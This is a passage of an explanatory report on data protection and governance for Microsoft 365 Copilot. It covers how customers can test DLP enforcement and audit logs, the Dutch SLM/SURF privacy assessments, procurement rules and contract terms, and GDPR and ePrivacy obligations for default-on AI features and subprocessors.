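Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) explains that the laptop gap arose because Microsoft's software looked up a file's label using its SharePoint or OneDrive address, which a file stored only on a laptop doesn't have. The Office program now reads the label and reports it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps* (2025) notes that each program is responsible for checking whether a DLP policy applies, so Microsoft has to get the check right in each one.

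### What a customer can test

Microsoft's software searches the email, applies the customer's rule and records what happened. A customer can see that the rule is switched on, but that doesn't show whether Copilot obeys it. A writer at Office 365 for IT Pros who covers these controls for a living had an affected tenant and didn't notice until a reader mentioned the problem. Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance specialist, told The Stack that an organization's security is only as strong as its provider's latest code update.

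Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, advises organizations to test how Copilot handles confidential content across email and documents. A tester can plant a labeled email like the one about Project Bunny, with an invented detail, such as a launch date, in the body. The detail is needed because Copilot may list a blocked item as a source without using its content. The tester also needs a similar email with no label. If Copilot can't find that one either, its failure to find the labeled email doesn't show that the restriction works.

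A test that covered only the inbox would have passed throughout the fault. The tester therefore has to put test messages in several folders and ask about them in each application that employees use. A change to a DLP rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot, so a test run sooner may not reflect it. A policy in simulation mode records matches without blocking anything, and Microsoft says its ready-made policy for detecting sensitive information in prompts starts in that mode.

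A company that ran this test on Sent Items every day would probably have found the fault soon after it reached the company's tenant. But the test can't show what Copilot did earlier. Office 365 for IT Pros ran it after the fix had arrived, so the Project Bunny result showed that the rule worked again, but not what had happened in the preceding weeks. A successful test also can't rule out that Copilot read the email and left its content out of the answer.

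### What the logs can show

A customer has to use Microsoft's audit log to investigate what Copilot accessed in the past. Microsoft says the log lists the files and emails that Copilot accessed for each answer, the label on each item, whether the access succeeded, and any policy that restricted it. An administrator could search the log for confidential emails that Copilot read during the weeks of the fault. The log omits the text of prompts and answers, so the administrator would need another tool, such as Microsoft's eDiscovery search, to see what Copilot told employees.

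Finding such entries would be good evidence that the fault had affected the company. Finding none would be weaker evidence that it had not, because the log can also be wrong. In August 2025, Zack Korman reported a way to make Copilot use a file without the audit record naming it. Until Microsoft fixed this, an employee could have obtained a summary of a confidential file and left no record of which file it was. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarize a document without linking to it or citing it, and the audit record listed the files.

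Labeling can also fail. On February 3, 2026, the day Microsoft logged the email fault, a separate configuration change disrupted Copilot functions in the office programs for about three hours. Microsoft (2026) said some users might have had problems or delays with automatic labeling. If a confidential document has no label, it doesn't trigger a DLP rule based on that label, and a search of the audit log for labeled items wouldn't find it.

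### Keeping data out of Copilot's reach

An organization can depend less on labels by hiding whole collections of data from Copilot. Restricted Content Discovery does this for SharePoint sites, and Office 365 for IT Pros recommends keeping critical files in sites it protects. Restricted Content Discovery doesn't help with email. Microsoft's software enforces this restriction too, so a customer has to test it the same way as a DLP rule.

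Moving the files out of Microsoft's cloud prevents Copilot from finding them in a search of the tenant, but Copilot can still work with a file that an employee opens in Word, even from a USB stick. To prevent that, the organization would also have to make Copilot unavailable to the employees or on the machines that use those files.

Customer-held encryption keys keep content from Copilot only if Microsoft's cloud can't use them. With Microsoft's Customer Key service, or a root key that the customer supplies, the cloud can still decrypt content to provide services such as search, and Microsoft says Copilot can return that content too.

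Copilot can't return items protected by Double Key Encryption, which requires a second key that the customer controls. It also can't return emails encrypted with S/MIME, a standard that lets only the holders of particular private keys read a message. If Microsoft's cloud has no usable key, an error in a DLP rule can't make the text readable there. This is a stronger guarantee than a label provides, but it also prevents the cloud from reading the text for purposes the company wants, such as search.

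Even this guarantee is limited on the employee's own machine, because the office program has to decrypt a protected email or document to display it. Microsoft says Copilot is unavailable in the program while the item is open, but the customer again depends on Microsoft's software to enforce that restriction.

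## Procurement: risk assessments, bans and contract clauses

An organization usually has the most influence over a vendor before it signs or renews a contract. It can test the product, refuse to use it, or ask for different terms. The Dutch public sector did all three with Microsoft 365 Copilot, through two bodies that negotiate for many customers. SLM Rijk, part of the Ministry of Justice, manages the central government's dealings with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. SURF is the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions.

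SLM had negotiated with Microsoft over privacy before. Rijksoverheid's *Memo stand van zaken Microsoft* (2019), a Dutch government memo, describes a 2018 study of the data that Microsoft's office programs collected. The study found that the programs didn't meet all GDPR requirements, but Microsoft had already agreed to an improvement plan when SLM published it. Microsoft had not agreed to such a plan for Copilot when SLM and SURF published their findings in December 2024.

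### How the assessors tested Copilot

The findings came from a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) by Privacy Company, a Dutch consultancy. A DPIA is a structured study of the privacy risks of a data use and the measures that reduce them. SLM's version covered the paid enterprise license, and SURF's covered the paid education license, which Microsoft sells only for adults. Both listed four high risks and several smaller ones. PONT Data&Privacy's *Privacy risks to Microsoft Copilot mapped out* (2025) notes that the DPIA covers only privacy. A company worried about trade secrets would need a separate assessment.

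PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* describes the tests in the 2025 update of the DPIA. Privacy Company used Copilot on Windows, on macOS and in a browser, intercepted its network traffic and examined its answers. It found 208 types of telemetry events, which are records of how someone used the service.

The assessors also checked Copilot's answers. In one test, Copilot had access to ten articles on SharePoint, and the assessors asked it about international data transfers. It suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles, but cited the same SharePoint article as the source for all five.

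To learn how long Microsoft keeps the data and what it does with it, the assessors had to rely on documents, answers from Microsoft and requests for access to personal data.

### Required service data

Much of the dispute concerned "required service data", Microsoft's name for all the data it has to process when someone uses an online feature of its office programs. For Copilot, the term covers everything sent with a request, including the prompt and diagnostic data. Microsoft says the diagnostic data contains no names, email addresses or file contents. But it can contain pseudonymous identifiers, so Microsoft stores it as personal data.

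*IBD Notitie m.b.t. DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a note from the Informatiebeveiligingsdienst, the security service for Dutch municipalities, points out that the office programs' diagnostic data setting doesn't affect the data Microsoft receives about Copilot. An administrator who picked the strictest level could therefore believe that Microsoft was receiving less of this data than it was.

### The four high risks

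**Access to personal data.** The GDPR gives people the right to request a copy of the data held about them. When the assessors tested this right by requesting data about Copilot use, Microsoft gave them incomplete results that they could not understand. An organization also needed an expensive license to retrieve an employee's data easily.

Microsoft had not published exactly which personal data it collected about people's use of Copilot. An employer therefore couldn't tell its staff what Microsoft recorded about them or judge whether Microsoft needed that data.

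Microsoft could formally keep the data for as long as a person remained a user, plus 180 days. For a long-serving municipal employee, that could exceed ten years. The longer the period a log covers, the easier it is to re-identify the person behind a pseudonym. If a log shows that one unnamed user at a small town hall worked every Sunday night for three years, a colleague might well know who it was.

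Copilot could generate false or incomplete statements about real people. Microsoft put a warning under each answer, but the assessors thought users were still too likely to miss errors, partly because the chatbot format encourages trust. Microsoft said the answers were becoming more reliable but didn't share its measurements. It also didn't explain its "responsible AI" content filter in enough detail for customers to judge whether it blocked too much.

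Three of these risks concern what Microsoft collects and discloses, but inaccuracy is a problem with the model's output that no privacy setting can remove.

The DPIA also covered default settings. According to Informatiebeveiligingsdienst, Microsoft had turned on access to Bing, where it can use data for its own commercial purposes. Employees could also reach consumer versions of Copilot from the office programs and Windows, even at organizations that had blocked Copilot, and could send content to Microsoft's public feedback forum. Administrators could turn off all three, but Informatiebeveiligingsdienst warned that Copilot's answers would become less accurate without Bing.

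### Advice against using Copilot

SLM concluded that organizations could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the law. It said in SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo to government IT leaders, that it had repeatedly asked Microsoft for measures and suggested some itself, but had received no concrete commitments. SURF advised its members not to use Copilot for now, according to VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024). Computable reported that SURF would withdraw the advice if Microsoft took suitable measures against the four high risks.

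SLM allowed existing pilots to continue if organizations kept them manageable, for example by not using Copilot across the whole organization, supervising the pilot properly and choosing tasks that weren't aimed at processing personal data. The Informatiebeveiligingsdienst likewise narrowed the DPIA's "do not use" recommendation to tasks involving personal data. It saw little or no risk in asking Copilot for a short text about an event for residents, but advised against ever giving it medical or criminal records.

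The advice was not binding, but some organizations followed it. Amsterdam decided not to start a planned pilot. Eindhoven University of Technology had already given Copilot to 50 employees in a pilot with about twenty other institutions. *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's Copilot*, an article in the university newspaper Cursor, reported that the university's privacy team would decide under what conditions the pilot could continue. The university would not offer Copilot more widely while SURF's talks with Microsoft went on.

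SLM also began to assess Copilot's effects on fundamental rights other than privacy, but stopped because the method didn't suit a general-purpose system. The public DPIA therefore left questions such as discrimination largely to other studies.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft made its first dated commitments in a letter to SLM, which Belghmidi reproduces in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. In the letter, the Microsoft executive Aleš Holeček set a deadline of April 4, 2025. The firmest commitment was to keep personal data in diagnostic records for no more than 18 months, except where Microsoft needed it longer for security or legal reasons. Microsoft also promised a reading guide for access requests and said it would consider improving the format. Finally, it promised more detail on the types of data it processed, why it processed them and how long it usually kept them.

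The commitments on accuracy were much weaker, because Microsoft could have kept them without changing the product. It said it would "discuss" an industry standard with SLM and "investigate options" for letting customers evaluate Copilot's output.

By September 2025, Microsoft had done enough for Privacy Company to lower all four ratings, two only to medium. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists two medium and nine low risks.

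| Risk in 2024 | What Microsoft did | Rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to personal data | Explained that some fields were empty because it collected no data for them, and promised better access to diagnostic data | Low |
| Lack of transparency | Expanded its documentation of required service data | Low |
| Re-identification | Limited retention to 18 months, with exceptions | Medium |
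| Inaccurate personal data | Announced changes to the interface that would prompt users to check answers | Medium |

Privacy Company still considered 18 months excessive. A customer could in theory shorten the period by deleting a user's account or leaving Microsoft 365, but neither is practical for a current employee.

During the negotiations, Microsoft also added a "Workplace Harms" filter, which stops Copilot from drawing conclusions about employees from their communications. For example, Copilot might refuse to tell a manager who on a team seems least committed. Many employees would welcome that, but Microsoft had published only four sentences about the filter's purpose, and customers could not turn it off or adjust it. If the filter removed something relevant from a summary, the reader might not know that anything was missing.

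Privacy Company also says those risks are low only if institutions take the recommended measures, which include blocking Bing, writing a policy on generative AI and monitoring the quality of work done with Copilot. A university that bought Copilot and left its settings unchanged could not rely on the September ratings.

SURF stopped advising against all use and told institutions to weigh the risks of each task. It asked institutions using Copilot to send it copies of complaints about inaccurate personal data, including complaints about filtering. It planned to reassess Copilot after six months and warned that the medium risks could become high again if Microsoft did too little.

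### The reassessment of May 2026

The reassessment left the advice and the two medium risks in place. On May 27, Kimmijser (2026) announced the result for Microsoft in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, writing that the four high risks "have now been mitigated or reduced" and that Microsoft believes customers can use Copilot in compliance with the GDPR. Microsoft says Copilot supports people's decisions without making them, so users should check its answers for accuracy. It also maintains that the 18-month retention period is no longer than necessary.

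SURF was more guarded than Microsoft and still saw several privacy risks despite the company's improvements, according to *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI*, an article in the University of Twente's newspaper (Kuipers, 2026). Both descriptions fit the same ratings, but a buyer who read only Microsoft's could miss that the disagreement over retention was unresolved. Microsoft had cut the retention period from up to ten years to 18 months by April 2025, and did not reduce it further in the next year.

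Microsoft doesn't mention in its announcement that Copilot's suppliers and processing locations had changed that spring. Flex routing, which can send European prompts abroad at busy times, took effect on April 17, and Claude was turned on in some office programs on May 4. An institution would need to check that the assessment covers both changes before relying on its ratings to approve them. The assessors could not have tested OpenAI's operation of models for Copilot, which began in July, or the wider activation of Claude planned for December 9.

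A DPIA describes a product at one point in time, but Microsoft can change a cloud service every week. Microsoft gave many customers two weeks' notice of flex routing, far less than SURF's six-month interval, which is already short for a study of more than 200 pages. An institution therefore has to compare each new notice with the version that the assessors studied. It also has to assess its own uses. In *Microsoft Update*, de Ranitz describes the SLM and SURF study as supporting individual organizations' own DPIAs, not replacing them.

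### Why institutions adopted Copilot anyway

The University of Twente planned to start a pilot for 250 employees at the end of September 2026. Its chief information security officer, Henk Swaters, told Kuipers that many people already used AI and that it was better to provide it safely than to withhold it. The university had its own AI model but lacked the computing power to offer it to everyone. Swaters conceded that Microsoft might not be the perfect choice, given the arguments for digital independence.

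Monterie (2026), in *UWV kan door met Microsoft Copilot, na stopzetten Mistral*, reports that the Dutch benefits agency UWV stopped using Le Chat, a European alternative from the French company Mistral, and continued a temporary trial of Microsoft Copilot. The responsible minister said the trial met the applicable security requirements.

Bundling can determine which supplier an organization uses before anyone compares products. At Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences, someone asked the college magazine why the college allowed only Copilot when a comparison had rated it poorly on privacy. The IT director answered that the college had first made Copilot available because it was part of the college's Microsoft 365 package (van Gameren, 2026, *Ik vraag dit voor een vriend*). A separate purchase would have given the college a chance to compare suppliers and ask for terms.

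### The European Parliament's ban

In February 2026, the European Parliament disabled built-in AI features on the work devices it issues to members and staff. Politico, which had seen an internal email, reported that the ban covered features such as writing assistants, text summaries and virtual assistants. Everyday programs such as email and calendars kept working.

The Parliament's IT department was concerned that some features sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could have done itself. It was still assessing how much data the suppliers received, and considered it safer to keep the features off until it knew. The Parliament could enforce this decision because it managed the devices, whereas SLM and SURF could only advise their members.

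The ban was also easier to carry out because it covered phone and tablet features that people could do without. It could not stop members from using AI on their own devices, where they might also read parliamentary documents.

### US federal purchasing rules

US federal rules concentrate on training. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money, issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. It requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from using nonpublic agency data, or their AI's output from it, to train publicly or commercially available models without the agency's explicit consent. Training is therefore opt-in, whereas GitHub's individual subscribers have to opt out. The requirement applies to purchases that agencies put out to bid from October 2025.

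The memorandum also encourages agencies to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features to products they have bought. But its definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with AI built in, and it gives a word processor as an example. The memorandum therefore protects an agency that buys a chatbot, but may not protect one whose word processor gains a chatbot in an update, which the agency is less likely to have chosen.

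In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates government-wide contracts, proposed a more detailed AI clause. It would bar both the contractor and the company behind the model from training on government data. It would also take precedence over the vendor's commercial terms, so a vendor could not weaken the protection by changing those terms online.

Other parts of the proposal had little to do with data protection. GSA wanted to limit contractors to American AI systems and to secure the right to use them for any lawful government purpose. Industry groups and lawyers for contractors objected that the clause was too broad, departed too far from normal commercial terms, and would make a company reselling a model responsible for a developer it doesn't control. The last objection has some merit for a small reseller, but without that responsibility the government's protections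 could bind only the company that signed the contract.

The clause was still a draft in April 2026, so it was not binding. Until GSA adopts it, agencies that want its protections have to write them into their own contracts.

### Terms a private buyer can ask for

A private company can ask for many of the same protections, but the wording has to fit the way vendors actually make changes.

| Term | What to specify | Why the detail matters |
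|---|---|---|
| Notice before changes | A message to a named person that explains what data will move, where it will go and what happens if nobody responds | Administrators can miss a general notice, especially over a holiday |
| Off by default | New features, models, suppliers, processing locations and uses of data all stay off until an administrator accepts them | Flex routing added no feature, so a clause about "new features" would miss it |
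| Approval of subprocessors | The right to refuse a new supplier and keep the rest of the service | A right to cancel is of little use to a company that can't work without the product |
| No training | A ban that covers fine-tuning, metadata, de-identified data and the vendor's affiliates | Atlassian bars its model suppliers from training on customer data but may use metadata to train models itself |
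| Separate switches | Independent controls for AI features, web search, training and telemetry, which the vendor may not combine later | GitHub merged its policies for chat and the cloud agent |
| Audit rights | Access to logs, permission to test the product, and a full report after any fault | Microsoft never disclosed how many tenants the confidential email fault affected |

Keeping changes off by default protects the customer more than notice does. A company that needs three months to assess a new supplier can't finish within GitHub's 28-day notice period, and a longer period would still depend on someone reading the message. If the change stays off until the company turns it on, missing the message only delays the change.

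The clause has to say what happens if the customer does not respond. A buyer could propose wording such as: "The vendor will not activate a new AI function, model, subprocessor, processing location or use of customer data until the customer's administrator accepts it. Failure to respond is not acceptance." Without the second sentence, a vendor could argue that a customer who received a notice and did nothing had agreed.

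The buyer also needs these terms to override the vendor's online terms. Many software contracts incorporate web pages that the vendor can revise, and an employee may click "accept" on new terms when opening a feature. Without an order of precedence like the one GSA proposed, a later revision could undo what the buyer negotiated.

Permission to test is useful even for a company with no plans to test soon. Privacy Company learned about Copilot's telemetry by intercepting traffic, and some software licenses restrict that kind of analysis. To check processing inside the vendor's cloud, the buyer would need an independent auditor's report.

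A contract can't physically stop a transfer, and the loss from a leaked draft or client list is hard to prove. So a buyer may prefer remedies that don't depend on the size of the loss, such as the right to leave without penalty, a refund, or written confirmation that the vendor has deleted the data and any copies.

### Why small customers seldom get these terms

Negotiating a contract can cost a small firm more than a year's licenses. Suppose a firm buys 20 licenses at $30 a month each, or $7,200 a year, and its lawyer spends 25 hours negotiating at $400 an hour. The legal bill is $10,000. The vendor has to pay lawyers too, and would rather lose such a customer than spend a year's revenue from it on a special contract.

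The vendor also has a technical reason to refuse. It runs the same cloud service for everyone, and a promise to one customer may require a setting that doesn't exist yet. If it promises different defaults to thousands of small firms, it has to check every release against all those promises. A vendor can justify that work for a ministry with 50,000 employees. Small firms often buy online or through a reseller, who usually has no authority to change the vendor's terms.

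A firm's threat to leave is also less credible when one supplier holds its email, files and calendars. Refusing only the AI is easier if the vendor sells it separately. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a CoreView survey of security leaders in which two-thirds of organizations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears that it could expose confidential data. CoreView sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, so it benefits from such fears, and "delayed or cancelled" groups short postponements with final refusals. Still, losing license sales gives the vendor a reason to improve the product that it wouldn't have if the feature were bundled into an existing subscription.

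Some vendors include certain controls only in their more expensive plans. Atlassian lets only its Enterprise customers switch off metadata contribution, and Google mostly limits the switch for Gemini in Gmail to its Enterprise plans. For a small firm, comparing plans is often more productive than asking for a contract clause. The accounting firm on Google's Business Standard plan is unlikely to persuade Google to add the switch, but it can work out whether the promise it wants to make to its clients is worth the price of upgrading.

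Small customers can also negotiate together. In July 2026, Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF* reported that the Dutch company AFAS had changed its personnel and payroll software after SURF found 14 high risks in it. The same month, Techzine's *Google Cloud krijgt DPIA-goedkeuring en mag in publieke sector gebruikt worden* reported that SLM's assessment of Google Cloud no longer showed high risks and that the central government could use the service. A single school could not have paid for studies like these or won the changes.

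Firms outside such a group can benefit too. SURF says all users gain from the privacy improvements Microsoft made to Copilot, and anyone can read the published DPIA. The DPIA gives a small firm evidence from independent tests, which it wouldn't get from Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025), a template for public-sector customers to fill in themselves. But the firm has to apply the recommended settings itself, and it has no group like SURF to ask Microsoft on its behalf what a new notice means.

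## Regulators and courts: what the law requires of default settings

Data protection law covers even the smallest firm on a vendor's cheapest plan, while a contract clause protects only the customer that negotiated it. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to information about identifiable people, including the names and messages in a company's email. It gives much less protection to source code or secret product plans, for which a company has to rely on contracts and trade secret law.

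The GDPR does not require new AI features to be off by default, but it does determine who must check a default and who is responsible if nobody does.

### Data protection by default

Article 25(2) requires a controller to ensure that, by default, it processes only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data the controller collects, how extensively it processes the data, how long it keeps the data and who can see it.

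The employer is usually the controller for workplace software, and Article 25 of the GDPR does not bind processors such as the employer's email vendor. The GDPR's introductory text only encourages software makers to design their products with data protection in mind. If a vendor ships AI summaries switched on and an employer that doesn't need them leaves them on, the employer breaks the rule. The maximum fine is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

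In its 2020 guidelines on Article 25, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national regulators coordinate, told controllers to assess the software they buy and switch off any function that has no legal basis or doesn't fit their purposes.

The GDPR expects controllers to be able to show that they comply. Suppose a housing association keeps tenants' emails to answer repair requests, and its vendor turns on a feature that summarizes every thread. The association could decide that summaries help it answer faster and record why it needs them. If nobody there considered the feature, the association would struggle to explain why the processing is necessary.

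The association could argue that summarizing messages is part of answering email, much as a search index is, so the purpose hasn't changed. This argument is fair when the same vendor processes the same messages in the same place. It is weaker when the feature involves another company or stores messages longer, and it fails when the vendor uses the messages to improve its own products.

A vendor that uses personal data for its own purposes is a controller for that use, so Article 25(2) binds it directly. Microsoft accepts this role for the queries Copilot sends to Bing. Regulators can also act directly against a vendor. In February 2026, Austria's data protection authority ordered Microsoft to stop tracking schoolchildren, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026).

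### New subprocessors and the right to object

Under Article 28, a processor may not bring in a subprocessor without the controller's written authorization. The controller can either approve each subprocessor by name (specific authorization) or agree in advance that the processor may add subprocessors (general authorization). General authorization is usual for cloud services. The processor must then announce each planned addition and give the controller an opportunity to object.

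The GDPR doesn't specify how many days a controller has to object to a new subprocessor. Under the EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors, if the controller doesn't object within the agreed period, that can count as authorization. The GDPR doesn't, however, accept silence as a person's consent to the use of their data.

The EDPB expects the vendor to point out each new subprocessor, and a list that customers have to keep checking is not enough. Microsoft's *AI Subprocessors overview* says customers can subscribe to changes in its list and should verify the status of AI subprocessors because some are on by default.

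Article 28 also requires the processor to follow the controller's documented instructions, including on transfers abroad. Under Microsoft's standard terms, those instructions include the contract, the product documentation and the customer's configuration of the product. Microsoft could therefore argue that a customer who left a setting at its default had instructed Microsoft to process the data that way. An employer that disagrees is safer choosing the setting explicitly than disputing the point later.

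The vendor must impose the same data protection duties on the subprocessor, and remains liable to the customer if the subprocessor fails to meet them. The customer is still responsible to its own staff and clients, and may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees.

### Transfers abroad

The GDPR requires a separate legal basis for transferring personal data out of the European Economic Area. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data to a similar standard. For the United States, the decision covers only companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. For other destinations, companies mostly use standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms the Commission has approved.

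In its 2020 *Schrems II* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the previous data-transfer agreement with the United States. It also required companies that use standard contractual clauses to examine the law of the destination country. If that law lets the authorities take data without adequate limits, a promise from the vendor may not be enough.

Flex routing, a Microsoft 365 setting, sends some Copilot requests abroad at busy times, and the legal requirements depend on where they go. Canada has an adequacy decision for commercial organizations, but Australia has none, so a request sent there needs standard contractual clauses or another safeguard. Processing a prompt abroad is a transfer even if the vendor stores nothing there, and remote access by staff in another country can be one too.

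### Telemetry and the ePrivacy rule

The EU's ePrivacy Directive, a separate law from 2002, protects people's devices as well as their data. Under Article 5(3), anyone who stores information on a user's device or reads information from it needs the user's consent, except to transmit a communication or to do what is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested.

The rule applies to installed software as well as to websites, where people know it mainly from cookie banners. When a program on a developer's laptop sends its maker the name of a command, the type of operating system and a device number, the maker is obtaining information from the device. The rule covers any information, personal or not, so a vendor can't avoid it by removing people's names, as it might under the GDPR.

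Some telemetry fits the exception, such as the version number an editor has to send to check for updates. Statistics about which commands people use are different, because the commands work equally well without them. GitHub's command-line tool collects such statistics by default, and on a strict reading GitHub would need users' consent first in the EU. Crash reports are harder to classify, because they help the vendor fix the program the user asked for, but the program can run without sending them.

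The rule binds whoever reads data from the device, so the vendor can't leave compliance to its customers as it can with Article 25(2). It is less clear who should consent at work. The directive refers to the "subscriber or user", and the employer usually holds the subscription while the employee uses the laptop. Regulators are also skeptical of consent from employees, who may not feel free to refuse. An employer can avoid this question by switching off optional telemetry through a central policy.

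### Fifteen days of silence

An employer in Hamburg renewed its Microsoft 365 subscription in June 2026. On July 9 a setting for models run by OpenAI appeared in its admin center, switched off. Microsoft would turn it on after 15 days unless the administrator selected "No users". The administrator went on vacation on July 10 and came back on July 27. (The employer is invented, but the schedule is the one Microsoft announced for "eligible customers".)

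The employer's contract includes Microsoft's data protection addendum, which sets the notice period that the GDPR leaves open. According to Microsoft's summary, the company used to promise at least six months' notice of any new subprocessor that would handle customer data, and 30 days for other personal data. On May 22, 2026, it added a separate rule for AI. PPC Land reports that Microsoft now promises 30 days' notice of subprocessors that support AI functions, and that customers can disable them "until at least 6 months after notice".

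Microsoft appears to have met the 30-day promise, but only if the period starts with the change to its list of subprocessors.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time from the list change |
|---|---|---|
| June 23 | OpenAI joins Microsoft's list of subprocessors | 0 days |
| July 9 | The setting appears in the admin center | 16 days |
| July 24 | Microsoft turns the setting on | 31 days |
| December 23 | The promised ability to disable OpenAI could end | 6 months |

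The employer had 31 days' notice about OpenAI but could use the switch on only 15 of them. An administrator who read the June 23 notice and wanted to refuse at once had to remember to come back in July. The addendum doesn't require the switch to be available for the whole notice period, so this probably isn't a breach of contract. A regulator could still ask whether 15 days over the summer gave the employer a real opportunity to object.

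Microsoft's best answer is that the switch kept working after July 24. The administrator who returned on July 27 could still block OpenAI, though requests from the previous three days might already have gone to OpenAI's servers. The words "until at least" in the clause set a minimum, so Microsoft may keep the switch for more than six months, but it hasn't promised to. PPC Land reads the clause to mean that the option to block a supplier expires after six months.

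The contract also lets customers cancel the affected service without penalty if they give notice before the notice period ends. For software sold as part of a suite, the cancellation covers the entire suite, according to PPC Land, so few employers would use it to avoid one AI supplier.

The renewal date can change the analysis because the addendum that applies is the edition current when a customer buys or renews (Microsoft, 2025). If the Hamburg employer had renewed in March 2026, before the AI rule existed, it could argue that Microsoft owed it six months. Microsoft might answer that OpenAI's models were a new feature with their own terms. An older edition allowed separate terms for new features, but if those terms were materially worse, the customer had to have a choice and keep the functions it already had (Microsoft, 2022). The switch offers that choice, and the models Microsoft runs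 itself still work without OpenAI.

Microsoft (2026) published another edition in November, and customers who renew now should check its notice clause before relying on the wording from May.

The employer has its own duties even if Microsoft kept every promise. Article 25(2) of the GDPR required it to decide whether it needed OpenAI's models. If it decides in August that it doesn't, it can't leave them on just because Microsoft turned them on. If it keeps them, it has to check whether any data leaves Europe, update its record of processing and its privacy notice where necessary, and consider whether its data protection impact assessment needs updating.

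Thirty days is short for that much work. Oliver Schmidt-Prietz, a privacy lawyer quoted by PPC Land, argues that a company's internal review can't operate "like an annual vendor refresh" if a cloud provider can add AI suppliers on a 30-day cycle. He wants companies to settle in advance who monitors the notices and who can decide, which the Hamburg employer could have done by naming a deputy for July.

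The shorter notice period also weakens a commitment that had mattered to a regulator. In November 2025, after long negotiations over seven deficiencies, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse concluded that organizations could use Microsoft 365 in compliance with the GDPR. One deficiency was poor notice of new subprocessors, and PPC Land reports that Microsoft's remedy included six months' notice for most of them. Half a year later, Microsoft shortened the period for AI subprocessors, the group it was most visibly expanding.

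### The Supervisor's case on Microsoft 365

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection regulator for EU institutions, found that the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke Regulation 2018/1725, the version of the GDPR that applies to those institutions. It opened the investigation in May 2021, after the *Schrems II* judgment, to check whether the Commission had followed earlier recommendations on Microsoft's products, according to the EDPS's *European Commission’s use of M365 infringes data protection rules* (2024).

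The EDPS (2024) decision of March 8, 2024, focused on the purposes of the processing, transfers abroad and unauthorized disclosures. The Commission's contract did not specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes. The Commission also failed to ensure adequate protection for data that left Europe.

The EDPS ordered the Commission to suspend the resulting data flows to Microsoft, its affiliates and its subprocessors in countries outside the EU without an adequacy decision, as ITPro's *European Commission falls foul of data protection regulations over Microsoft 365 use* reported. The order took effect on December 9, 2024, which was also the Commission's deadline for bringing the rest of its Microsoft 365 use into compliance. The Commission submitted a compliance report three days before the deadline. Both the Commission and Microsoft challenged the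 decision in court, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*.

The EDPS closed the case on July 11, 2025, and announced this on July 28. Wiewiórowski (2025), in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365*, the Supervisor's letter to the Commission, found that the situation had "significantly changed" and that the infringements were remedied. The letter credits several measures:

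- The Commission specified the types of data and the purposes in more detail, and gave Microsoft and its subprocessors binding written instructions.
- The amended contract lists which recipients in which countries may receive the data.
- Microsoft finished its EU Data Boundary and moved more of the staff and data centers that provide the service into the EU.
- New terms restrict when Microsoft may disclose data to authorities and when it may keep such a request from the Commission.

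Some transfers to countries without an adequacy decision continue. Wiewiórowski accepted them because they were small and exceptional, and because the law allows such transfers for important reasons of public interest. A private company would find it hard to use that justification.

The order was addressed to the Commission, as Microsoft's customer. The Commission had to account for what Microsoft did with its data and could not use Microsoft's standard terms as a defense. An ordinary employer is in the same legal position but has far less bargaining power.

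The closure gives an employer less reassurance about Microsoft 365. It rests on an amended contract, and a firm on standard terms doesn't have the Commission's list of permitted recipients. It also predates flex routing, OpenAI's new role and the addition of Claude to Copilot. Wiewiórowski notes that the Commission has measures to keep the purposes of data processing specified even if Microsoft changes how its services operate, but he doesn't describe them. Those measures would help other customers with default-on features more than any other part of the settlement.

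PPC Land's *Microsoft gets EU hall pass despite admitting it can't protect European data* (2025) criticized the outcome. In June 2025, a month before the closure, Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France told French senators under oath that Microsoft could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach US authorities without French approval. The Commission's new terms reduce the risk of unlawful disclosure and require Microsoft to report most requests, but they can't cancel a US court order. Wiewiórowski's conclusion that no such disclosures take place therefore depends partly on how Microsoft would act if US and EU law conflicted.

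### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws. It is not yet law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on October 21, 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The European Parliament expects to have its own position in February 2027, and only then can the Parliament and the Council negotiate a final text.

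The Commission did not propose changing Article 25 or 28, and published summaries of the Council's position mention no change to either. So an employer would still have to check its defaults, and a vendor would still have to announce new subprocessors. The package would mainly affect what counts as personal data, what companies may do with it to build AI, and when software may read a device.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
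|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Data would not be personal for a company that can't reasonably identify the person | Keep the current definition and add rules on pseudonymized data |
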